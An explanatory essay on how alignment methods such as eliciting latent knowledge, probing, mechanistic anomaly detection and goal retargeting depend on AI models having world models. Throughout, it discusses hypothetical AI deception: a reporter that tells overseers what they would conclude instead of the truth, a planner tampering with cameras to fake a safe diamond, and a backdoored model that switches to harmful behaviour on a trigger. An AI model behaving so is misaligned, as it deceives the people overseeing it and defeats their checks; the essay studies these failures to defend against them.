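# Which AI alignment strategies depend on models having world models, and which do not

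## What a world model is, and how a safety method can depend on one

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Many alignment proposals assume that a trained system contains a world model, an internal representation of the state of some domain, such as the pieces on a game board or the contents of a room. If it does, people might read that model, query it, or define a goal in terms of part of it. Other proposals use only the system's outputs and the rewards it gets in training.

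Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. But footage can also look good because a thief has tampered with the camera. The owners can try to catch this by judging what the system does, using more cameras and studying the footage more closely. This method doesn't depend on what is inside the system, but it fails if a plan fools every sensor. The owners can also ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there, on the theory that a system able to forecast footage from a tampered camera must represent the tampering somewhere. That could work even when every sensor is fooled, but only if something inside the predictor represents where the diamond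 is and the owners can access it.

### Reading activations and changing them

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, and the numbers it computes for a particular input are called its activations. Engineers choose the training procedure but not what the activations come to stand for, and nothing in the network labels them.

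Researchers usually find out with a probe, a small model they train on the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the standard method. For the vault, researchers would collect cases in which people know for certain whether anyone tampered with the camera. They would record the predictor's activations *h* in each case and fit a linear formula, *Wh* + *b*, that guesses the answer from *h* alone. If the formula does well on new cases, tampering is decodable from the activations.

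But a flexible enough probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. One check is to train a second probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with the first probe's. The gap gives some idea of how much the activations contributed. Barez and colleagues also cite a finding that a complex enough mapping can match even a network with random weights to any causal model the researcher chooses. This is why people in the field prefer linear probes and distrust complex ones.

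Probes only read activations, so to test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations mid-computation and watch the output. They can remove a piece of information by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along the probe's direction *w*, which leaves *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*. They can patch by copying that part from a run on a different input, or steer by adding a multiple of some direction to *h*. If patching "tampered" into the vault predictor makes it forecast the footage a doctored camera would show, the representation affects the output.

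Interventions can give misleading results too. A network may hold the same information in two places, so if removing one part leaves the output unchanged, that doesn't prove the network wasn't using that part. Adding a direction can disturb several things at once, so it can produce the expected change for an unexpected reason.

### A definition with a robot vacuum in it

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build their definition out of the same parts. There is a world *W*, and an observation function α that turns the state of the world into the network's input. The network is a function *f* from inputs to outputs. Cut it at some layer, so that *f* = *f*₂ ∘ *f*₁: the first half, *f*₁, turns the input into activations, and the second half, *f*₂, turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a world model if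 there is a simplified version of the world, *M*, and a simple map *g* from activations to *M*, such that

φ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ α

where φ is a simple function that takes the world directly to *M*.

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. *W* is a real living room, α is the robot's camera, and *M* is the robot's state on a floor plan of the room. There are two ways to get from the room to the floor plan. In the first, φ, a person looks at the room and marks the robot's position on the plan. In the second, the camera takes a picture, the first half of the network turns the picture into activations, and *g* reads the robot's position from the activations. If both ways give the same position, the network has a world model of the room. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, and part of their behaviour may still come from rules of thumb.

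If *g* did not have to be simple, it could work out the robot's position from scratch, and nearly any activations would qualify. So *g* has to come from a limited class of functions fixed in advance, typically the linear functions, in which case *g* is a linear probe. For a messy real world, a simple φ is one that a person can understand and apply.

Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could recover *M* directly from the input. If the vacuum got its coordinates from a beacon instead of a camera, its activations would contain its position, but only because the input did. The same problem is less obvious with text. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain geographic information that a linear function can roughly recover, so finding geography in a language model's activations doesn't by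 itself prove that the model worked it out. The "emergent" condition excludes cases where the output itself reports *M*, since the task then forces the network to compute it.

A world model is "causal" if its state predicts some varying aspect of the output, including when an experimenter changes that state by hand. The standard example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the sentiment of the review. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. The neuron is a partial model because it affects the tone of the text but doesn't determine the next character. For the vacuum, the equivalent test would be to change the encoded position to the far side of the sofa and see whether the motors respond as if the robot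 were there.

Under this definition, good behaviour is never enough to show that a system has a world model. If a program reproduced a memorised table of tic-tac-toe positions without error, Li and colleagues would not say that it had a model of the game. They also suspect that general-purpose systems will at best have a "local" world model, one that operates on some inputs and not on others. Such a model might not operate on strange burglaries, which are the ones the vault's owners most need to ask about.

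### Where things are, and what happens next

The floor plan shows where the robot is, but not where it would end up if it turned left. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, a world model predicts those effects. It takes the current state and an action and gives the next state, or a probability for each possible next state, written *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026) starts from this loop of state, action and next state, and concedes that AI researchers have no consensus on what the term means.

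The MIT researcher Jacob Andreas proposed a scale that helps distinguish the senses of "world model". Melanie Mitchell illustrates it with the solar system in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next is a map, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can predict that. Only a simulator can predict what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The definition by Li and colleagues describes maps, while planning needs something closer to a simulator.

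A system can be a world model in one sense but not the other. The vault's predictor takes in actions and predicts future footage, so a reinforcement-learning researcher would call the whole predictor a world model. Li and colleagues point out that such a network need not *contain* a world model in their sense. It could predict pictures of a diamond without having a part that represents the diamond, and the owners' question is about that part.

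### Six properties that a strategy may assume

"The model has a world model" can therefore mean several things, and safety proposals differ in which of them they need.

| Property | What it requires | In the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A simple function recovers the fact from the activations | A linear probe tells tampering from no tampering |
| Used | Altering the representation changes the output as if the world had changed | Patching in "tampered" changes the forecast footage to match |
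| Coherent | Inputs that lead to the same state get the same treatment, and inputs that lead to different states get different treatment | Two break-ins that leave the vault in the same condition count as the same situation from then on |
| Predictive | The world model gives the result of each action as well as the present state | It covers what would follow from locking the east door, even if nobody locks it |
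| Belief-like | An internal state tracks the truth and guides many different outputs consistently | One state governs the forecast, the alarm and the answers to questions |
| Expressible in human concepts | The representation translates into terms that people use | Some translation leads from the predictor's variables to "the diamond is in the vault" |

People most often confuse the first two, but neither implies the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports something similar for probes of behavioural states. Many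 of the features a probe relied on were readouts with little influence on behaviour, though a smaller set drove both the probe and the behaviour.

Some safety methods, such as alarms, need only decodability. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on a model with a planted fault that made it behave normally when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and switch to a harmful policy when the year was 2024. A detector built without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, from pairs of prompts such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, picked out the triggered cases with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The detector could work whether or not the model used the direction it measured, but editing that direction would change the model's goal only if the model used it.

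Coherence doesn't follow from either property, because both can hold in some situations and not others. A predictor might represent the diamond correctly in every familiar kind of burglary, use the representation each time, and still treat the same empty pedestal as two different situations depending on how it was emptied. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak sense of "world model", which requires only that the state of the world is decodable, from a strong sense, which also requires that the world model is coherent, causally used and able to support generalisation to new situations.

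Prediction is more demanding. A world model that correctly predicted the result of every sequence of actions would have to be coherent, at least about any difference between states that ever shows up in what happens next. Correctly predicting only the usual sequences doesn't guarantee this. Even a model that predicts perfectly might not be decodable, however. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and gives a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's policy, meaning the choices it makes when given different goals. The procedure doesn't identify which activations to look at, or show whether a linear probe would find anything there.

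A belief is by definition used, and it must also be consistent across outputs, though how consistent and by what standard is disputed. The sentiment neuron is used, because it steers the tone of a text, but it doesn't have to be called a belief. A belief doesn't have to be predictive either, since a system could register that the diamond is gone without being able to predict any of the consequences.

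A world model may also not use human concepts, and this problem is harder to see. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the owners think in terms of "inside the vault" while the predictor stores what is at each point (*x*, *y*, *z*). Translating between the two is easy, because one can check which points lie inside the walls. There may be no such recipe for other concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that a network's concepts need not correspond to anything people can name, so a world model could be coherent, used and predictive but still unreadable. A successful probe shows that a human concept is a simple function of the activations, but only in the cases people were able to label. The match may not hold in cases where no person can tell what happened, which are the ones the vault's owners wanted to ask about.

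### Three kinds of dependence

A safety method can need one of these properties in three different ways.

The plainest form of dependence is working dependence, where a method cannot operate unless the model has a world model of the stated kind. For example, the forum post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes to align AI systems by reading their world models completely, which is impossible if a system has no world model in recognisable concepts.

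A method has guarantee dependence when people can run it on any model, but the argument that it is safe assumes that the model has a world model. For example, two AI systems without world models can still debate in front of a human judge, but the hope that the honest side will win depends on the debaters being able to tell which claims are true.

In threat dependence, only the danger requires a world model. Extra cameras in the vault work against any controller, but the *planned* tampering they are meant to catch requires a controller that can predict what the cameras will show.

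The difference matters most if some class of models turns out to have no coherent, predictive world model. A method with a working dependence on one would be useless for those models. A method with a guarantee dependence might still perform well, but there would be no argument left for trusting it. If a method's dependence lies only in the threat, the finding would be good news, because those models could not carry out the plans the method was meant to stop.

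## Eliciting latent knowledge: training a model to report what it knows

The example of the diamond in the vault comes from eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a research problem that Christiano and colleagues published through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. Latent knowledge is information about the world that a model uses in its computation but that may not appear in its outputs. The task is to train the model to report this knowledge when people ask for it.

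Their system, the SmartVault, pairs the footage predictor with a planner. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The planner then searches for an action sequence whose predicted footage would get a high rating. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge only the footage.

ELK adds a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor. It takes a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and computes an answer from the predictor's activations. If the answers were reliable, the planner could throw out every plan that got a "no", and nobody would have to understand how the theft worked. Christiano and colleagues also want the system with a reporter to take about as many resources to train as the system without one, and to predict footage about as well, because developers will be tempted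 to use the unsafe version if it is much better.

The obvious way to train a reporter is on situations where people are sure what happened. For instance, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering it tried would be easy to spot. People would label these cases and train the reporter to match the labels, hoping it would still answer honestly when a stronger AI operated the vault.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

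To see how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. An arrow means that one variable depends on another. The predictor fills in the footage so far and the planned actions, computes probabilities for all the other variables, and reads off the next stretch of footage. The hidden variables might be anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. People also have a Bayes net, with different variables, which they use to infer where the diamond is from the footage and the actions.

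Training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A direct translator converts the predictor's hidden variables into human ones, for instance by turning coordinates into "inside the vault". A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage, without using the hidden variables.

Suppose the training set contains the first three cases below, and the last two come up later.

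| Case | Diamond on pedestal? | Camera shows | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Yes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain theft | No | Empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| Theft, with a crooked photo taped over the lens | No | Crooked photo | Yes | No | No |
| Theft, with a perfect recording fed to the camera | No | Diamond | No | No | Yes |
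| No theft, but a doctored feed shows one | Yes | Empty pedestal | No | Yes | No |

If each wrong answer adds one point to the loss, both reporters have a training loss of zero. These labels therefore give gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, no information about which reporter to produce. On the last two cases, the translator's loss is still zero and the simulator's is two, but the loss is no longer being measured.

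Human error makes things worse. Suppose the perfect recording gets into the training set and a person, fooled by it, labels it "yes". Training then penalises the translator for its correct answer but doesn't penalise the simulator, so it favours the simulator. The planner is also likely to find plans that produce such recordings, since the footage looks good and a human simulator will approve it.

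Christiano and colleagues use the Bayes net only as a test case. They expect real predictors to mix rules of thumb, different models for different situations and methods nobody has thought of, rather than run a single inference on a Bayes net. But they want a training strategy that works however the predictor reasons, so one consistent case in which it fails is enough to reject it. They also expect messy predictors to do something like Bayes-net inference some of the time, and they doubt that the rest of their reasoning would make honest answers any easier to get. The Bayes net is a fair test if the goal is a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary training run would end in a human simulator.

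### Better labels, and a theorem about their limits

Adding correctly labeled cases like the perfect recording to the training set would break the tie. A person could produce such cases by operating the vault, trying to fool the people watching, and then labeling the results. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong, but one that simulates an observer thorough enough to check for each of the hundred software flaws an operator might have thought of would get them right.

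People could also first use AI assistants to improve their own understanding, perhaps through techniques such as debate, and then set harder puzzles. Christiano and colleagues answer that gradient descent may discover some facts more efficiently than science can, even with AI assistance. The predictor might have learned about a quirk of transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to everyone. A reporter that simulates the best-informed humans available would match every label and still miss a theft that used the quirk.

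*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this pattern as a theorem. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. In the vault example, let *Y* be whether the diamond is there, *D* the agent's answer, and *E* the evaluator's verdict on that answer. The evaluator can't see *Y* directly, so the reward depends on whether *D* matches *E*.

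They separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if *y* is the value that the agent itself considers most likely, given what it has observed:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations), for every alternative *ŷ*

with the probabilities taken from the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes an honest call that isn't truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two coincide for a capable enough agent whose observations settle the matter. This suggests that rewarding true answers might be a way to get honest ones.

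If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator, which is Friedl and colleagues' more general term for the human simulator. Their main theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The goals "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will conclude" then reward the same behaviour in training, and an agent that always pursues the second goal will look perfect until it meets a case the evaluator gets wrong. A training strategy that doesn't favour some optimal agents over others may therefore produce the simulator, so no feedback strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

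Much of that conclusion is already in the premise. If a method might return any agent with a perfect training record, and one such agent is a simulator, then the method might return a simulator. The proof does show more precisely where the difficulty lies. It assumes that the agent and its developers share all their variables, so the problem would remain even if the model's concepts matched ours perfectly.

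The theorem is also only about certainty. It doesn't give a probability, so "may" could mean one training run in two or one in a million. Gradient descent finds some solutions much more readily than others, so behaviour-only training could produce honest models nearly every time without contradicting the theorem. Developers couldn't prove it from a record of good behaviour, but they could stop relying on behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to supply some of the feedback.

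Christiano and colleagues had already looked for ways to favour a translator over a human simulator by penalising features of the reporter's computation. A penalty on complexity might work for smaller predictors, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while a translator only needs rules for converting variables. But as predictors grow, the conversion rules may keep getting longer while the human model stays the same size, so the simulator would be simpler for a large enough predictor.

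A penalty on computing time does better, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. The penalty still fails if simulating a person's reasoning on the training cases is easy enough.

People could also compare the reporter's answers across situations. If it reports tampering in only one of two nearly identical break-ins, the one where a person could see it, people have reason to be suspicious. A more elaborate reporter might learn to look consistent on every check people can apply, though Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight". In 2021 Christiano estimated a perhaps 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works in the worst case.

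### What counts as knowing

All of these proposals assume that the predictor knows where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues list features that together make a strong case that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, but they say that none of these features is necessary, and they don't define knowledge.

The most important requirement is that some feature of the model's computation must be robustly correlated with the fact in question, and that correlation must cause the model to get a lower loss. Suppose a group of activations is high whenever a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. These activations count as evidence of knowledge if they help the model predict the footage more accurately, but not if they only happen to correlate with thefts.

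The same feature must contribute to the model's forecast for the particular input people are asking about. For that input, the forecast must fit the real world much better than it would fit a world in which the reporter's false answer was true. The other criteria are that the question is about something definite, with effects that people roughly understand, and that the model can predict how people use the relevant words.

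These criteria come closer to requiring that a representation be used than to requiring any of the other five properties a strategy may assume. A linear probe need not be able to decode the representation, since the reporter may be a sizeable network, as long as it is practical to train. Some translation into human terms must exist, but only for the question at hand, and the predictor need not have a concept of a diamond. The criteria require only partial coherence, since a robust correlation has to hold across many burglaries but not in every one. They don't require a predictive world model either. The SmartVault's predictor forecasts the results of actions because its designers built it to, but a network that only classified photographs could also know things in this sense.

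A belief would guide both the footage a model predicts and the answers it gives. In a predictor with a human simulator attached, the feature that tracks the theft affects only the footage. So ELK doesn't assume that the model already has beliefs in the full sense, but aims to make one internal state guide both outputs. Researchers have used truth probes, which are meant to distinguish true statements from false ones, to study the separate question of whether language models already have such states.

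ELK can work only if the predictor uses a representation of the theft. Without one, there is no direct translator for training to find, whatever the loss function.

### When there is nothing to elicit

One could reply that if the predictor doesn't represent the tampering, there is no knowledge of it to elicit, and perhaps nothing to fear, because such a system could hardly tamper deliberately.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives a counterexample, at least in spirit, from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a random number *a* smaller than *n*, computes *a*ⁿ, and checks whether the remainder after dividing by *n* is *a*. Every prime passes. Nearly every other number fails for most choices of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for all of them. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). It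 passes because its prime factors are all different and subtracting one from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

Now suppose someone who has only the Fermat test searches for a prime that is larger than 3 and divisible by 3. No such prime exists, but a search that tries every *a* for each number will reject every candidate until it reaches 561, then report success. It finds 561 because it selects for passing the test. The test has no step that distinguishes 561 from a prime, so it contains no hidden knowledge that 561 is not prime.

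A planner could find camera tampering in the same way. Suppose a predictor correctly forecasts steady footage of the diamond both for a plan that keeps the diamond in place and for a plan that fools the camera, with no recoverable difference in how it reaches the two forecasts. The planner chooses plans by their predicted footage, so if fooling the camera is easier than guarding the diamond, it will tend to choose the plan that fools the camera, even though no part of the predictor represents the deception. This danger requires only accurate forecasts and a search over plans.

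If such cases exist, they cause problems well beyond ELK. A loss function that rewards honest answers is useless when no efficient procedure could compute those answers. Interpretability would fail too, because even a full understanding of the predictor would not reveal which kind of plan it was evaluating.

It's hard to say how likely this is. ARC calls the situation "extremely weird", since it would mean that the predictor had a very weak understanding of the difference between a real scene and a faked one. Number theory is also somewhat reassuring, because better tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers. The post's author knew of no function that could give the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms with no known efficient way to tell which was at work. But people had the Fermat test long before they had the better ones, and a network might likewise have only the weaker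 test. The post gives about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart, as a general principle strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

As one fallback, ARC considers hardening the sensors until tampering with them is more difficult than protecting the diamond. This behaviour-only strategy could still work where there is no latent knowledge for ELK to elicit, but people would have to keep improving the sensors indefinitely to stop their own planner from tampering with them.

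### A dictionary that fits every answer

Even when the predictor represents the theft, an honest reporter might learn the wrong correspondence between words and parts of the predictor. Suppose the reporter is guaranteed to translate faithfully according to whatever correspondence it has learned. Training will then favor a correspondence that makes the teacher's answers true, and there may be many.

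In the three training cases above, "the diamond is on the pedestal" could refer either to the variable for the diamond's location or to a variable for "the footage looks normal and shows a diamond". Both dictionaries fit all the labels. With the second, the reporter answers "yes" to the perfect recording, and that answer is true by its own dictionary. A large predictor has a huge number of variables and combinations of variables, so the labels alone are unlikely to identify the intended reading. In the extreme case, a reporter could predict the teacher's answer and then choose whatever dictionary makes it true.

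More data will rule out dictionaries that fit by accident, but not those that follow the teacher's judgement, for the reasons Friedl and colleagues proved. One possible remedy is to train the reporter on labels that interpretability researchers have assigned to parts of the network. The reporter would then have to take account of how the predictor works, but it would also copy the researchers' mistakes. ELK therefore requires both that a translation into human concepts exists and that something picks out the right one.

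Even a correct translation of the predictor's variables might not be enough. *Is ELK enough?*, a forum post, describes a predictor that saves computation by reusing its diamond variable inside a simulation. If a plan leads into a simulated world that contains a simulated diamond, the variable stays at "present" whatever happens to the physical diamond, and a faithful translation of it would give the owners the wrong answer. The post responds that the predictor must still represent somewhere that it is now modeling a simulation, or it couldn't safely reuse the variable. The owners would then have to ask about that as well.

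### Checking for unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center's later approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to avoid the dictionary. It starts with trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. Researchers look for an explanation, in terms of the network's weights, of why the predictor forecasts such a stable image in those cases. When a new plan also produces footage of the diamond, they check whether the same explanation covers that footage, and flag the plan if it doesn't.

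Suppose the predictor simulates physics in detail. In the trusted cases, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the image still doesn't change, but now because the robber built the fake to match. The original explanation no longer applies, and a detector could flag this without having any variable labelled "diamond" or "theft".

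Here *f* is a number computed from the model's output, such as how safe the diamond appears, and *D* is the set of trusted cases. For a new input *x*\*, the detector must determine how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and the average of *f* over *D* comes from the reasons that make *f* vary within *D*. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which looks for strange inputs, this one looks for strange processing, so it should ignore an odd-looking input that the model handles in the usual way.

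The method requires fewer assumptions about the model's concepts than ELK's reporters do, because it needs neither decodable facts nor a translation. It still requires that tampering work through a different mechanism from the normal one, and that people can tell the two apart with reasonable effort. The Fermat example casts doubt on the second assumption. The trusted set also has to be clean, because a subtle theft included by mistake would count as normal. A flag shows only that the reason was new, and a new reason may be harmless.

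ARC suggested backdoors as a practical test. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear in response to a particular trigger. Given only clean examples, a detector must recognise when an output came from the backdoor. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran a related test on language models with built-in quirks. They tried many kinds of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They concluded that the technique may be useful where the stakes are low, but high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

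Part of the difficulty is knowing what counts as a single mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that current methods for taking networks apart can identify which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are, because the network's parameters implement the mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using influence functions, which estimate how far the model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same parameters. A new output would look suspicious if it had little of this overlap with any trusted example, and nobody would have to describe the mechanism behind it.

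The idea is no longer central at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer, writing in a personal capacity, lists it as an optional ingredient of the group's plan that is "mostly on the back burner". Winer reports that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and admits to not knowing how to spell out how it would work, though some colleagues remain optimistic.

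ARC now works on estimating how a network behaves directly from its weights, without running it on samples. Its guiding conjecture is that for any type of network, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. ARC already has one that beats sampling for simple layered networks with random inputs. The eventual aim is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director commits the next six months mainly to this agenda of finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment. The plan relies heavily on the model's internals but would not require anyone to translate the model's picture of the world into human terms. It would still need a precise definition of a catastrophe,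 and Winer calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

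## Finding a model's goals by looking inside it

Some proposals related to eliciting latent knowledge aim to identify a model's goals rather than its knowledge, because its behaviour in training may not be enough to show what those goals are.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to navigate mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things would earn the same reward in training. But if the doors are blue and some red objects aren't doors, the two agents would go to different places.

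This is the same problem that the human simulator poses, but with goals instead of answers. Developers could test the agent with blue doors, but only if they realise that colour might matter. The two agents respond differently to a blue door, so they must differ internally. If people could read that difference, they would know which agent they had before it encountered a blue door. This is the best reason to look for goals in a model's internals.

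### Learned optimisation

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches for network parameters that do well on the training objective. The network it finds may be a collection of rules of thumb, or it may also be an optimiser with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is getting the mesa-objective to match the training objective, and the outer alignment problem is getting the training objective to match what people want.

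Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Only an optimiser has a mesa-objective, so people who look inside a network for its goal assume that it contains an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to produce a coherent objective, and say that this assumption needs more work.

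### Retargeting the search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes using this structure directly, by "retargeting the search". If a network searches for plans that achieve a goal, people could replace that goal. They would first identify the network's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". They would then find the search process and rewire its goal input to that concept.

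The method has a working dependence on three things inside the model:

- a general-purpose search, which can look for ways to achieve many different goals;
- a goal that is separate from the search, so that people can replace one without breaking the other;
- a world model that contains the variables the new goal refers to.

If all three exist, retargeting removes the inner alignment problem, because people set the internal objective themselves. They still have to choose the right objective, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. People would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, because otherwise a misaligned system could emerge before they intervened.

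Some commenters on Wentworth's post doubted that trained networks would have a search that is so easy to separate from its goal. One pointed to Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with specialised rules for judging which moves are likely to win. If its goal were instead to finish with as many pawns as possible, those rules would be little help and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Training favours efficient systems, so it may favour shortcuts that work for only one goal.

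Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignoring walls is a useful guide to any destination. People also seem to have a retargetable search, since a colleague can find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and then work out how to ship books abroad by Christmas. But Wentworth conceded that most people don't use this ability much of the time.

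Another objection was that retargeting can't make use of partial success in interpretability. In a debate between two AI systems, even a crude tool that showed a few of the opponent's active concepts might expose a dangerous plan, but someone who has found only half of a search process can't retarget it. In case the assumptions fail, Wentworth argues that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. If so, the strategy depends on those assumptions partly because the threat it addresses does too. This argument depends on whether dangerous agents need such a search.

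### A goal has to be about something

Suppose the vault's planner chooses the plan *p* with the highest expected score

E[*U*(*z*) | *p*]

where *z* stands for the variables in its world model after the plan has run, and *U* is the goal. If one of the variables is the diamond's location, *U* can be 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 when it isn't.

Now suppose the system predicts only the camera's pixels and has no variable for the diamond or anything from which to work out its location. Then *U* can only be a function of the pixels. If *U* were "the picture shows a diamond", for example, a perfect fake recording would score 1. Nobody could find the goal "the diamond is safe" in this system or install it there, because nothing in the system distinguishes a safe diamond from a fake recording of one, which leaves nothing to connect the search to.

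The system doesn't have to store the variable itself, as long as *U* can compute it from variables the system does store, such as coordinates. But the system must be able to predict the variable, because a linear probe that reads where the diamond is now can't rank plans by where the diamond will end up. The world model must also be coherent enough for one goal to cover every case. If it represents the same empty pedestal as two different situations, a goal could penalise one and not the other.

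Goals such as "do what the user intends" are harder to specify than goals about diamonds. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that a system could have concepts for what people care about, but that these concepts could still be very fuzzy. A search that optimises hard for a fuzzy concept may settle on cases that fit the concept but not what the user intended.

### Reading the world model and nothing else

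If the variables are the hard part, people may not need to find the goal at all. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis argues that being able to read and edit everything in a system's world model would be enough for robust alignment, even if the system's plans and values stayed opaque. Ruthenis also describes several ways to get there.

People could fine-tune the system on a goal defined over its world model, such as the diamond's location, instead of one defined over camera footage. They could also keep only the world model and either train a new policy on top of it or run a hand-written search algorithm over it.

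Ruthenis expects world models to be easier to read than goals. Many parts of a system have to draw on the world model, so its concepts should have a consistent format, and people who worked out the format could read all of them at once. Learned habits and values don't have the same need for a shared format, so people might have to decipher them one by one. As Ruthenis admits, current language models don't show such a unified world model. Researchers who edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome found that it talked about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome.

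One objection is that a world model doesn't explain motivation, since a guard and a thief can have the same picture of the vault and want opposite things. But Ruthenis claims only that a readable world model would let people specify a goal precisely and build an agent around it.

How well this answers the objection depends on the route. A hand-written search deals with motivation best because it has whatever goal its programmers give it, but they have to write a search good enough to compete with a trained one. Fine-tuning keeps the old motivations, and the system might learn to satisfy the new measure in training without adopting it as a goal. A fresh policy has no old motivations, but people still have to train it, so the problem of the red doors can come back.

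### An agent with more than one goal

A trained system may have many dispositions, each of which controls its behavior in certain situations, rather than a single goal. Ruthenis calls these dispositions "shards" and describes them as functions that take a few variables from the world model and push the agent towards certain actions. Such an agent could have a good world model but no single place where its goal enters a search.

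Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found something like this in a network of 3.5 million parameters. In training, the network was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner region of the maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner.

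In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverge, three distances predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps needed to reach it. This looks more like reacting to nearby cheese than planning by comparing routes.

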